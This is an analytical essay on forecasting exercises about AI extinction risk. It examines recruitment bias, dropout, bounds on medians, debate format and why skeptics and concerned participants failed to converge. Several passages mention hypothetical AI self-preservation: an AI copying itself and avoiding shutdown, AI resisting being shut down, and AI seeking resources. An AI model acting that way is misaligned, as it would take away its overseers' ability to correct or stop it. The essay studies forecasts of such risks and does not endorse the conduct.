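After FRI published the tournament results, a commenter on the EA Forum suggested that the experts and superforecasters differed in personality. Superforecasters already forecast in their free time, so joining another tournament is routine for them, but it is an odd thing for most experts to do. The experts who join may therefore be unusually open to experience, a personality trait that includes an interest in unconventional ideas. The commenter guessed that openness also makes people more willing to accept arguments that AI could wipe out humanity this century.

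This explanation holds only if open people are more likely both to join and to give higher estimates. The commenter had no personality scores to support either claim, but took the experts' higher dropout rate as a sign that experts had doubts about taking part. Experts may also have left because they were busy.

A rough calculation suggests that openness could contribute to the gap between the experts and superforecasters without being its main cause. Suppose the experts were a full standard deviation more open than the superforecasters, which would be a large difference, and openness had a correlation of 0.3 with people's estimates. In the invented field, estimates have a standard deviation of about 2.24 in log-odds, so the difference in openness would separate the groups by 0.3 × 2.24, or about 0.67. That is roughly a third of the 2.09 gap between them at the end of the tournament.

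The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports that skeptics in the 2023 collaboration tended to spend more time on each question, met deadlines more often and communicated a lot by email, "suggesting they may be more conscientious". Some early reviewers of its report guessed that the concerned participants were more open to experience. FRI treats both ideas as subjects for future research.

Meeting deadlines is also a poor measure of personality. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, who are used to answering many questions on time, while the concerned participants may have had less time to spare. A better test would be to give everyone a personality questionnaire and check, within each group, whether more open superforecasters and more open experts give higher risk estimates than their peers. Even a clear link wouldn't show who was right about AI, because open people might be too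 worried or everyone else might not be worried enough.

### Who is missing?

Researchers at the leading AI companies are hard to recruit for a long debate, and a list of published authors also misses many of them. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts' researchers think company staff are probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey because their employers now publish less at the venues it samples from. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. In 2023, the median answer was at least 5% among both company and university respondents, but company researchers who still publish may differ from those who no longer do.

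FRI tries to reach such people directly for its current expert panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says that FRI targets highly cited AI scientists, important technical staff at leading AI companies, prominent economists and influential policy experts. This brings in people who would probably ignore an open call, but FRI has to decide who counts as prominent, and the people it invites may still decline.

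Prominent public skeptics have different reasons to stay away. Someone who has called fear of AI absurd may feel that spending two months debating that fear would make it look respectable. Changing their mind would also mean contradicting their public statements. FRI's 2023 skeptics included only two domain experts, although Field's survey found that skepticism isn't rare among people who work on AI.

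Other people think that a probability of AI catastrophe is meaningless. If they write 0%, the organiser will count them as extremely confident that AI is safe, and if they leave the question blank, they won't affect the median. Suppose 30 out of 100 researchers reject the question and the other 70 give a median of 5%. Counting the 30 as zeros would move the median to about the 20th-lowest of the 70 answers, which could be far below 5%. Leaving them out would hide a major disagreement. An organiser can avoid both problems by reporting the median of the 70 and stating that 30 rejected the question.

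### What organisers can do about it

Karger has said he would like to start from a defined list of perhaps 2,000 experts. If 4% agreed to take part, he would again have 80 participants. They might be no more typical than the experts of 2022, but he could find out how they differed from the other 1,920.

To do that, he would need to record how many invitations bounced, how many people refused and what reasons they gave. He could also send everyone on the list a short survey, including a question about AI risk, before mentioning the debate. If the people who later agreed to join had a median of 6% and those who refused had a median of 2%, he would know how far self-selection had shifted the starting estimates. Some people would ignore the survey too, but probably fewer than would turn down several weeks of work.

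With this information, he could correct the results by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. Each group's weight is its share of the field divided by its share of the sample. In the example of 1,000 researchers, each concerned volunteer would count as 10 ÷ 35.7, or 0.28 of a person, and each of the others as 90 ÷ 64.3, or 1.4. Weighting makes the result less precise, so 100 volunteers would provide about as much information as 78 people chosen at random. Weighting also works only if the volunteers in each group resemble the people in that group who didn't volunteer, and a concerned researcher with four months to spare for a tournament may not think like one who is too busy.

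Better pay could reduce the problem before it needs correcting, because it gives people with no special interest in AI risk a reason to join. *Expert Survey* reports that a fee for participants is under consideration for future rounds. AI Impacts' payment works out at about $200 an hour, roughly four times the lowest rate in the 2022 tournament. Paying 80 experts $200 an hour for 40 hours each would cost $640,000.

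A short survey may get a higher response rate for about the same money by inviting fewer people and paying them more. The reader who criticised the AI Impacts survey suggested inviting perhaps 4,000 researchers at random and offering them $100 each. If 35% replied, the payments would total $140,000, about the same as paying $50 to each of the 2,778 respondents in 2023. The survey would get about half as many answers, but the share of invited researchers who didn't reply would fall from 85% to 65%. Researchers who consider the question meaningless probably wouldn't reply even for higher pay, so the organiser would still have to count them separately.

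## How many people dropped out, and what could that do to the results?

A commenter on the EA Forum, discussing FRI's full account of the 2022 tournament, gave the dropout rates as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. At those rates, about 17 of the 89 superforecasters and 41 of the 80 experts would have dropped out, leaving about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts.

The commenter mentioned these figures in passing and didn't explain what counted as dropping out. A single dropout rate can include both experts who left in the first week and missed the whole debate and experts who saw nearly all of it and skipped only the final revisions.

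The commenter also didn't mention whether FRI's final medians included the last forecasts of people who dropped out. Keeping those forecasts would hold the group's membership steady, but it would treat dropouts as if they stopped changing their minds when they left, which makes persuasion look weaker. If FRI removed them, the first and last medians would describe different groups of people. FRI's later medians do cover a somewhat different group from its earlier ones, so it probably removed at least some of those forecasts.

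Superforecasters stayed longer, which is unsurprising. They had earned the title by answering questions for months, so FRI was inviting people who had already shown that they could stick with a tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) lists recruiting and retaining better forecasters as one of four causes of the Good Judgment Project's accuracy, and estimates that recruitment and retention contributed roughly 10%. One participant in the 2022 tournament, who found it a drag at times, said online that they kept going because they had committed to it, wanted to see more forecasting in the world, and were earning money. A nuclear specialist with a full-time job has less reason to care whether forecasting becomes more common.

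### How a median can move when nobody changes their mind

Dropout can narrow the gap between two camps even if nobody changes their mind. In an invented example, five skeptics give estimates of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and five worried people give estimates of 3%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Nobody changes their estimate during two months of argument, but the two skeptics with the lowest estimates and the two worried people with the highest drop out. The skeptics' median rises from 0.5% to 1%, the worried camp's falls from 10% to 5%, and the gap between the medians, measured in log-odds, shrinks by almost half.

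Dropout can also hide real persuasion. Suppose instead that the debate persuades everyone in the worried camp to halve their estimate, to 1.5%, 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The two with the lowest estimates then leave, perhaps because they no longer see much to argue about. The remaining three have a median of 10%, the same as the whole camp's median before the debate.

| Situation | Skeptical camp's median | Worried camp's median | Gap in log-odds |
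|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at the start | 0.5% | 10% | 3.10 |
| Nobody persuaded, four most extreme people leave | 1% | 5% | 1.65 |
| Worried camp persuaded, its two lowest members leave | 0.5% | 10% | 3.10 |
| Worried camp persuaded, nobody leaves | 0.5% | 5% | 2.35 |

FRI's survey after the tournament is a real example of a median changing with the group's membership. The superforecasters and AI experts who answered it were less worried about extinction from AI than their full groups. The median was 0.225% for the superforecasters who answered, compared with 0.38% for the full group, and 2% for the AI experts who answered, compared with 3%.

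If less worried people were also more likely to stay during the tournament, dropout could explain part of the AI experts' fall from 6% to 3%. Suppose 16 of the 32 AI experts left, which is about the rate for experts overall. Suppose also that the 32 experts' first estimates had a median of 6% and varied as much as the answers in the invented field from the section on the 2023 camps. About 12 experts would then have started below 3% and 20 above it. If 4 of the lower group and 12 of the higher group left, the remaining 16 would be evenly split around 3%, so the median would have halved even if nobody changed their estimate.

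For this to happen, experts with higher estimates would have to leave at nearly twice the rate of the others, 60% compared with 33%. That is a large difference, but nothing FRI has reported rules it out. The least worried experts may instead have left more often, since someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to stay and argue. In that case, the experts who stayed changed their minds by more than the medians suggest.

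### Who leaves, and who is left to argue with

Dropout can distort the results even if an organiser compares each person's last estimate with their first. For example, a camp of 20 might include ten people who would move by 1 in log-odds after hearing the other side out and ten who wouldn't move at all. The average movement among those who remain is 0.5 if nobody leaves, 0.2 if eight persuadable people and two stubborn ones leave, and 0.8 if two persuadable people and eight stubborn ones leave.

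Either pattern is plausible. People without firm opinions may care less about the subject and give up sooner, and some may dislike discovering that they have no good reply. But people who are certain they are right may see little point in spending another month on the question. Participants who have written online about losing interest mostly mention the workload. One said the tournament demanded so much effort that they gradually lost motivation and engaged less than they had wanted to. If workload is the main cause, the people who left may be no easier or harder to persuade than anyone else, but a few comments can't establish that it is.

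Each dropout also leaves the other side with one fewer person to argue with. FRI's tournament started with 2.8 superforecasters for each AI expert. If AI experts left at the same rate as experts in general, it ended with about 4.5. Superforecasters who never changed their minds about AI may have had little chance to question someone who worked on it, especially late in the tournament. The remaining experts were increasingly outnumbered, which may have put some pressure on them to move toward the majority. That would fit the results, since the experts' median estimate fell by half and the superforecasters' by only about a quarter. But changes in who remained in each group could produce the same pattern even if nobody changed their estimate.

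The effect of the departures depends partly on when they happened. Experts who left during the first two stages took no part in the exchange between the groups, while those who left in the last stage could have argued with superforecasters for weeks and influenced them before leaving. FRI could distinguish these cases by publishing the number of people in each group who were active at each stage.

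### How far off could the medians be?

Researchers can sometimes limit how much dropouts could have changed a median, even without knowing anything about the dropouts' views. They calculate the median twice, first assuming that all the dropouts held the lowest possible estimates and then that they all held the highest, and the two results are the worst-case bounds.

Of the 89 superforecasters, 17 left and 72 stayed. The median of all 89 answers would be the 45th-lowest. If everyone who left would have answered lower than everyone who stayed, they would fill the lowest 17 places, and the median would be the 28th-lowest of the 72 remaining answers. If they would all have answered higher, it would be the 45th-lowest of the 72. The median for the full group must therefore lie between these two answers.

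More generally, if a share m of the group is missing, the full group's median lies between these two percentiles of the people who stayed:

(0.5 − m) ÷ (1 − m) and 0.5 ÷ (1 − m).

| Share missing | Lowest possible position of the true median | Highest possible position |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44th percentile | 56th percentile |
| 19% (superforecasters) | 38th | 62nd |
| 30% | 29th | 71st |
| 40% | 17th | 83rd |
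| 45% | 9th | 91st |
| 51% (experts) | no limit | no limit |

If the superforecasters' answers varied as much as those in the invented field, and 0.38% is the median of those who stayed, the median for all 89 would be between 0.20% and 0.74%, a fairly narrow range. Even the top of that range is well below the AI experts' 3%, so dropout among superforecasters can't explain why the two groups disagreed.

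The experts' median can't be bounded in the same way, because 41 of the 80 experts dropped out. If their estimates were all higher or all lower than those of the experts who stayed, the median for the full group would depend on those unknown estimates and could be close to zero or close to 100%. The bounds are already very wide before dropout reaches one half, so the difference between 49% and the experts' actual rate of 51% matters little in practice.

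Even without a limit, some values are more likely than others. For the AI experts' true median to be as low as the superforecasters' 0.38%, at least half of the 32 experts would have to be at or below that figure. Under the same assumption about how widely answers varied, about 3 of the 16 who stayed would be that low, so about 13 of the 16 who left would have to be as well. That seems very unlikely, since the group's median was 6% at the start. Dropout is therefore a much greater problem for the claim that the experts' estimate fell from 6% to 3% than for the claim that the experts were more worried than the superforecasters.

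### What the leavers' first forecasts could add

Many of the people who dropped out presumably gave a private estimate in the tournament's first stage. An organiser would then need to guess only how much those estimates might have changed, and could use the largest changes among the people who stayed as a guide.

Suppose the 16 missing AI experts had started with a median of 6%, like the group as a whole, and that none of them would have moved by more than 1.25 in log-odds. This limit allows for a large change of mind, since it is how far the concerned participant who went from 60% to 30% in 2023 moved. The leavers' median would then have ended between 1.8%, if they had all moved down by the full amount, and 18%, if they had all moved up by it. If we combine them with 16 people who stayed and ended with a median of 3%, and again assume that answers in both halves varied as widely as in the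 invented field, the median for all 32 is between 2.3% and 7.7%.

This range includes the original 6%, so it is still too wide to establish that the experts became less worried. But it replaces a range with no limits, and it uses information that FRI probably already has. A simple comparison of first estimates would also help show whether the experts who stayed had started at 6% and changed their minds, or had started at 3%, in which case the median fell because other people left.

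### People who stay but do less

Participants can also stay enrolled but gradually do less, which some call attrition of effort. One participant thought this contributed to the lack of convergence in 2022, but that other causes mattered more. The organisers had required people to post on the forum when the teams first formed, but no longer did when the two groups met after months of work. Another participant, however, recalled that most of the best discussions came in the later stages.

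A dropout rate doesn't count people who submit a final forecast without reading the other side's arguments. If they repeat their earlier forecast, it looks as if the debate failed to persuade them.

Even the people who kept working had to divide their time among many questions. In Astral Codex Ten's blog post about the results, *The Extinction Tournament*, McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, says he felt that the organisers had spread the persuasion "too thinly over 59 questions". He would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

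McCluskey's main success shows how slow the work could be. Another participant found it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the participant came to think the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey suspected that the participant had similar doubts that he never got round to describing. An organiser looking only at the participant's forecast might have seen no change, even though one of his objections had weakened.

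The minimum commitment of 36 to 48 hours works out to between two and a half and three hours per question for someone answering 15 questions, and well under an hour for someone answering all 59. That time had to cover reading, forecasting, writing explanations and talking to teammates, so someone who did only the minimum may have spent very little of it discussing AI extinction with the other group. Many people surely did more, but *The Extinction Tournament* is probably right that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions isn't enough for most people to work through an unfamiliar argument.

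### Eighty hours and 31 hours

The 2023 collaboration avoided much of this by covering only AI. Every participant worked for at least 25 hours, so uneven effort was a bigger problem for FRI than dropout. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, or about ten a week, while the median concerned participant worked 31 hours, or about four a week.

These figures include more than the time each camp spent debating. The difference between the camps must come mainly from what people did on their own or on the forum, such as reading, working out forecasts and writing, because each video call between two people took the same time from both camps. At the typical pace, forecasting the cruxes and the four longer questions would have taken about nine and a half hours, leaving the median skeptic about 70 hours for everything else and the median concerned participant about 21. In practice the skeptics spent longer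 on each question, which would explain some of the gap.

The hours also don't measure what people knew before they started. The concerned camp consisted of domain experts, some of whom had presumably thought about AI risk for years, while some skeptics had to learn the arguments from the assigned reading. An expert who put in 31 hours may have been as well prepared as someone new to the subject who put in 80.

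The skeptics worked more hours than the concerned but moved less, by 0.18 in log-odds compared with 0.29, which doesn't fit the idea that extra hours made people easier to persuade. Two camps are far too few to show that hours have no effect, especially as some of the concerned lowered their estimates because of outside events. FRI could learn more by checking whether, within each camp, the people who worked longest moved further than the others.

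The imbalance matters more for what the skeptics heard. Even a careful objection from a skeptic tests the concerned camp's case only if someone answers it. Because the concerned participants worked about four hours a week, some objections may have received a short reply or none. The small change in the skeptics' views is therefore better evidence that the arguments they heard failed to persuade them than that the best possible arguments would have failed.

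Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether poor engagement explained the lasting disagreement and found moderate evidence against it. They pointed to the hours participants worked and to how well each camp could summarise the other's arguments, both during the project and in later surveys. The summaries are a useful check because people who had barely engaged would struggle to write them. But one reader noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first point in the concerned camp's own summary, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. So the skeptics may have understood most of the opposing case without giving its central claim as much weight as their opponents did.

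### Collaborations that people abandoned

Dropout also seems to be common in other exercises where people with opposing views work together. In 2019 the blog Slate Star Codex held a contest for adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagreed about a question wrote about it together. A forum commenter later reported that the projects took a lot of work to coordinate and that many teams dropped out.

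If one expert leaves a tournament of 169 people, the others carry on, and the organiser still has that expert's early forecasts. In a contest like this, though, a team that loses one of its two co-authors may produce no joint essay at all. Readers see only the teams that finished, so they can easily overestimate how well such partnerships usually go.

The same gap affects research on scientific collaborations. Isch and colleagues found their participants mainly by searching for published papers, so they would usually have missed projects that failed before publication. They did identify one failed collaboration, in which the scientists gave up on a joint paper and published separately, but none of them replied.

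In their most favourable result, 27 of the 29 scientists who took part (93%) said they would do an adversarial collaboration again. But the researchers had contacted 87 people. The true share among those 87 could be anywhere from 31%, if all 58 who didn't take part would have refused to do it again, to 98%, if all 58 would have agreed. Neither extreme is likely, and a busy scientist may ignore a survey about a project they enjoyed. The range also excludes anyone the researchers didn't find, and those with the worst experiences may never have produced a paper.

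FRI avoided one part of this problem by publishing the results of its two exercises even though the camps didn't agree. But some people dropped out of the tournament, and they may include those who found the exchange most frustrating.

### How organisers can limit the damage

Medical researchers face the same problem when patients stop taking a drug before a trial ends. They usually report results for everyone who started (an intention-to-treat analysis), because the patients who do well enough to finish may not be typical. Debate organisers can do something similar by publishing how many people in each camp started, how many remained at each stage, and what those who dropped out had estimated before leaving. FRI could still publish these figures for 2022.

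It also helps to report how estimates changed among people who gave both a first and a last one. In the invented example where the four most extreme people left, this comparison would correctly show no change. In the example where dropout hid real persuasion, it would show that the median among the worried camp's three remaining members fell from 20% to 10%. But the comparison works only if enough people answer the same question early and late, and too few did on the tournament's shorter-run questions. It also can't show how the estimates of people who left would have changed, since they may have been easier or harder to persuade.

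The best solution is to lose fewer people. At no extra cost, an organiser could hold back part of each person's pay until they give a final forecast. Some people might then stay only for the money and repeat their old forecast, so the organiser should also ask everyone for a few sentences explaining why their forecast has or hasn't changed.

Organisers can still ask people who leave a debate for a final estimate. Offering $100 to each of the 58 people who left the tournament would have cost at most $5,800. If 30 of the 41 missing experts had accepted, only 11 of the 80 experts, or about 14%, would have been missing at the end. The median for all 80 experts would then have had to lie between the 42nd and 58th percentiles of the answers collected, whereas with 41 missing it could have been anywhere.

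It is harder to keep people active than to get a final estimate from them. Scientists in the survey by Isch and colleagues recommended written agreements at the start that serve "almost as a contract", and some wanted a named person to keep the project moving. The arbiters among them said they had to push busy collaborators to meet deadlines. In a debate about AI risk, a moderator could play a similar role by checking each week which objections had received no answer and asking someone in the other camp to reply. Requiring a minimum number of replies until the last day would also help, particularly if the two camps don't meet until people have been working for months.

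## Was it the people or the format that kept the camps apart?

Many people stayed to the end of both exercises, worked hard, and still disagreed. FRI may have run the debates in a way that made persuasion hard, or gathered people who were unlikely to change their minds. The question could also have made agreement difficult, because nobody can check an answer about 2100 for decades. Each explanation would lead us to expect something different if FRI tried again.

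| Main cause | Different people, same exercise | Same people, better exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A poor format | They would stay as far apart as they started | They would move closer |
| Firm views among those who took part | People with less settled views would move closer | They would stay apart |
| Loyalty to a team or community | People with friends on both sides would move closer | They would move closer only if the new format weakened those loyalties |
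| A question without feedback | They would stay apart | They would stay apart on 2100, but might agree about events that come sooner |

### What participants said went wrong

Damien Laird, who took part in the 2022 tournament, said he had often had conversations in which both people learned something and changed their views, but he wasn't sure he had ever had one in a comment thread, where people reply hours or days apart. He kept wanting to set up a chat server and calls so people could examine their assumptions. He accepted that calls would have been hard to organise and would have made the exchanges much harder for researchers to analyse.

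Peter McCluskey thought the first round of persuasion was probably moderately productive, but that further discussion achieved very little after a couple of weeks. The persuasion stages went on for nearly three months. He also complained that the organisers spread people's attention over 59 questions. The two criticisms are compatible, because people can quickly run out of short points to make about dozens of questions without ever reaching the long argument that one of them needs.

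McCluskey also blamed his own preparation. In a passage that Rosenberg and colleagues quote, he says he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many users worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people considered recent advances hype. He wasn't prepared to argue with them and never found a way to get them to look closely at the evidence. A skeptical participant complained that most of the worried side had only a surface understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with serious criticism of their views. So at least one person on each side thought the other side hadn't studied the relevant evidence or arguments closely enough, a problem that better preparation could partly fix.

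The background material may have influenced people too. It listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results on AI risk, four of which were 5%. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others didn't want to look crazier than Toby Ord, whose 10% was on the list. But everyone saw the same list, so it should have pulled the superforecasters and experts together. The superforecasters' median stayed far below 5%, so the list can't explain why the two groups disagreed.

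All these accounts come from people who chose to write about the tournament afterwards. Blaming the format is also more comfortable than admitting that one's best argument failed, so their complaints are better evidence of what went wrong than of how much it mattered.

### A better format with different people

The 2023 collaboration fixed much of what they had complained about. It covered only AI. Participants talked to an opponent on video calls, where FRI asked them to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. Moderators started forum threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when the discussion became combative.

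In log-odds, the gap between the camps narrowed by 0.47 in 2023, almost the same as the 0.45 in the 2022 tournament. If comment threads and scattered attention had been the main obstacle in 2022, the gap should have narrowed much more in 2023. Both figures are uncertain, because people dropped out in 2022 and few took part in 2023, but they show no sign that the better format made a large difference.

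FRI changed the people at the same time as the format, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. It replaced the tournament's experts with a new concerned camp, and it chose skeptics with low estimates. But for the 11 skeptics, the second exercise comes close to the test in the last column of the table, because all of them had been through the tournament. They got a better format and new opponents, and their median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%. This is evidence against the format being the main reason for their low estimates, though FRI had picked them from people the tournament had failed to persuade.

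A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the collaboration tried to get around this problem by combining the two results. A fairly ordinary group of superforecasters hadn't changed their minds under poor conditions in 2022, and a more skeptical group hadn't changed theirs under much better conditions in 2023. The commenter concluded that the less skeptical 2022 group probably wouldn't have changed their minds under the better conditions either.

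This conclusion depends on a good format helping everyone about equally. Suppose a good format moves people with firm views by 0.1 in log-odds and people with unsettled views by 1, while a poor format moves nobody. FRI would then see no movement among ordinary superforecasters in the poor format and almost none among firm skeptics in the good one. It would miss the good format's large effect on people with unsettled views, because it never put ordinary superforecasters through that format.

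One of the two domain experts among the skeptics defended the evidence in the same discussion. The expert argued that the result was still informative, even though FRI had chosen the camp for its skepticism, because the debate could have exposed holes in the skeptics' early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points, but didn't.

Scientists who run experiments together can get new data on the point in dispute, which FRI couldn't offer its participants. Even so, when Isch and colleagues asked whether a collaboration had changed either side's beliefs, only about 34% of respondents reported a change, while 24% reported none and about 41% said it was complicated. One respondent called it "the wrong question to ask", arguing that science is about theory and evidence, not what scientists believed beforehand. Slow changes in belief are therefore not unique to FRI's participants or to debates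 about AI, although people who have built a career on a theory may be especially reluctant to give it up.

### Could each camp explain the other's case?

FRI considered four explanations for the disagreement. The camps might not have engaged with or understood each other, or they might differ in what they expect by 2030, in what they expect in the longer run, or in their views of the world beyond AI. To test the first explanation, FRI asked everyone at the end of the project to name the three best arguments on each side. It then compared each camp's own case with the other camp's version of it.

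The skeptics' own arguments for a low risk fall under six headings: many things would have to go wrong in a short time, killing everyone is hard, theory without real examples deserves little weight, there is little evidence that AI will want to harm large numbers of people, humans will probably manage to control it, and 2100 is too soon. The concerned camp's version of these arguments covers the first three and the point about control, but has no heading for AI's motives or for timing. Leaving out timing matters because the camps' median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world were four centuries apart.

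The skeptics' version of the concerned case was closer to the original. It included the difficulty of using historical rates for something unprecedented, the speed of recent progress, and the technical problem of making AI pursue the right goals. It also noted that AI systems with very different aims might all seek resources and self-preservation, and that developers face pressure to be careless. One reader noticed that it left out the point that survival requires many things to go right. But FRI illustrates that point with only one participant's remark, so it may have been less central to the concerned case than its place at the top of the list suggests.

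The skeptics were also much more likely to say that one of the best reasons for concern is that people should be cautious about extreme dangers even when they are unlikely. Someone can accept that argument and still put the risk at 0.1%. Perhaps the skeptics found it the easiest part of the case for concern to agree with because it didn't require them to change their estimate.

FRI also asked what the camps thought of each other. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants, satisfied and dissatisfied alike, may have been judging manners more than understanding. A few added that the other group had misunderstood them or had its facts wrong.

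Rosenberg and colleagues call all this moderate evidence against poor engagement or misunderstanding as the main cause. Karger went further in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris. He thought FRI could reject that explanation, though he invited readers to judge for themselves. He saw no evidence that people would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours on the project, but nobody has tried that, so the possibility remains open. FRI itself lists longer projects, meetings in person and research staff for each participant as worth testing.

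"Moderate" seems the better description. Each list pools the answers of up to 11 people, each asked for only three arguments, so a camp could produce a nearly complete summary even if every member knew only half the case. FRI also acknowledges that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach than being able to summarise an argument.

The test is also weak evidence of whether the participants were typical. FRI had recruited skeptics who explained their forecasts well and concerned participants who could present their views clearly, so their skill at summarising arguments isn't surprising. Their summaries make it harder to dismiss them as careless or ignorant. But a person can describe an opposing argument accurately and still be far less open to it than most of their colleagues, and FRI's survey couldn't detect that.

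### Long arguments and a slowly changing world

FRI found more support for the explanation that the camps see the world differently. Many skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned started from cases in which less intelligent species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps.

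Such starting points can produce very different estimates from similar judgments about each step. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, and each has an 80% chance of doing so if the earlier ones have. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Now suppose survival requires six things to go right, each with the same 80% chance. The chance of survival is then about 26%, and the chance of catastrophe about 74%. The skeptics said that extinction requires many things to go wrong, and at least one concerned participant said that survival requires many things to go right. Debating whether a particular step deserves 70% or 80% wouldn't settle which of these descriptions is better.

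But trust in long arguments may result from the camps' positions rather than cause them. One commenter on FRI's summary pointed out that AI has never caused a catastrophe on this scale, so a skeptic can appeal to history, while anyone who predicts one has to argue from theory. Another said FRI shouldn't call this a general difference in worldview until it knows whether the concerned also trust long arguments about other subjects. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they may simply be attached to the conclusion.

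FRI could test this by asking both camps to judge long theoretical arguments about economics or medicine. If the concerned camp also trusted those arguments more, the difference would come from the people, and an organiser would get different results by recruiting people who reason differently. FRI leaves open whether the difference extends to other debates and whether training or personality explains it.

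### Teams and peers

One participant in the 2022 tournament wondered whether strong team identities had made both groups stubborn. FRI had kept superforecasters and experts apart for the first two stages, which gave each group time to settle on a shared view before meeting the other. In 2023 FRI named the camps. One skeptic, given the alias Blake, disliked the name "risk-concerned" and put it in scare quotes, because Blake was also concerned about the risk but thought extinction by 2100 much less likely than that camp did. When asked to state the other side's best arguments, Blake wrote as one of its members and complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

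The cruxes give stronger evidence that peers matter. For both camps, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers' estimates of AI risk would change over time. FRI suggests that people may defer to their peers, or may assume that something surprising must have happened if colleagues whose reasoning they trust have changed their minds. FRI thinks the second explanation is more likely, and it is a sensible way to react.

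An argument from an opponent may have less influence than the same argument from a friend. Mixed teams and better software wouldn't change whom participants trusted before they arrived. An organiser could learn more by recruiting some people with close colleagues on both sides and checking whether they change their views more than the others do.

### Looking for confirming evidence

In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that people on both sides may have been looking for evidence that they were right. They contrast this with ideal Bayesian reasoners, who revise their probabilities in proportion to the strength of new evidence, whether or not they welcome it. The failure to converge is easier to explain if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

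The article's evidence is about the strongest believers in AI risk, whose forecasts were extreme only for the distant future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, perhaps because their own conclusion seemed so obvious to them.

Neither finding is decisive. The extreme forecasts may reflect a belief that the danger is decades away. And someone whose colleagues mostly worry about AI may overestimate how much others worry because those are the views they know. A fairer test would look at both ends of the range. If people in general seek confirmation of their views, the firmest skeptics should underestimate how much others worry.

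Even ideal Bayesian reasoners needn't move closer when they see the same evidence. Suppose one person puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 25%, and they see a result that both consider three times as likely in a world where a catastrophe is coming as in one where it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by three, so the first goes to 0.3% and the second to 50%. The gap in log-odds is still 5.81, but the gap in percentage points has nearly doubled.

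Skeptics and concerned participants should move closer together in their estimates of the risk if each group hears strong new arguments from the other. If participants were reasoning well, the small amount of convergence suggests that they heard few arguments that were both new and strong. That would fit McCluskey's impression that discussion soon stopped being useful, and it doesn't require anyone to have been biased.

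### Waiting for evidence that would matter

Both the people and the format can matter more when a question has little past data to go on. Astral Codex Ten observed that superforecasters and experts agreed where they had clear past data, as on global warming, but disagreed about events that had never happened. The same people in the same tournament could therefore agree on some questions. This doesn't show that the format could create agreement, since people who rely on the same data may agree before they talk.

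FRI had hoped that events before 2030 would supply the missing evidence, but even resolving one of its best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Karger said this was the explanation he was saddest not to find support for. Popular topics, such as AI's economic effects in the near future, were weak cruxes. A war of at least a year between major powers would change the concerned camp's estimates considerably, perhaps because governments at war might rush to develop AI.

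The 5% figure covers one question at a time. FRI didn't ask how people would respond if several surprising things happened together, so it can't tell how much a run of bad or good news would narrow the gap.

The skeptics gave little weight to theory but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. They predicted that their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if METR found an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. That is a move of 2.31 in log-odds, more than 12 times what their median moved during eight weeks of debate.

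The concerned also expected to become less worried if nobody had found such abilities by 2030, because AI would have improved for years without an obvious danger appearing. So both camps described themselves as open to evidence that a debate can't supply. These are only predictions of how they would react, but if they are right, a single convincing test result would have had more effect than either a better discussion forum or more open-minded opponents.

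Even then, the camps might interpret the result differently. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who already expects dangerous AI may imagine a system that holds out against powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may imagine a much milder fault that engineers soon fix. Both could correctly predict "yes" and still disagree about whether it was the event they had been worried about.

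## Would other people have changed their minds?

In 2022 and 2023, 180 people argued about catastrophe by 2100 in FRI's two main exercises. The result might not hold for other people, other subjects or later years. A class of students might change its estimates after a debate that left FRI's participants unmoved. FRI's participants might agree quickly about something they could test in a laboratory. Either group might respond differently now, because AI has changed so much since 2022. The researchers don't claim to have covered everyone, and in their *Risk Analysis* article they call for research on other samples of experts.

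### An audience at Harvard

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger of superhuman AI. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using counterarguments gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares, the moderator and the speaker, also did the research for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares what the audience thought before and after.

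Attendees estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges on their phones, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate, using the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, though a few people switching ranges can move a median that far. In all, 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range.

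| How much people had heard about AI risk before | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
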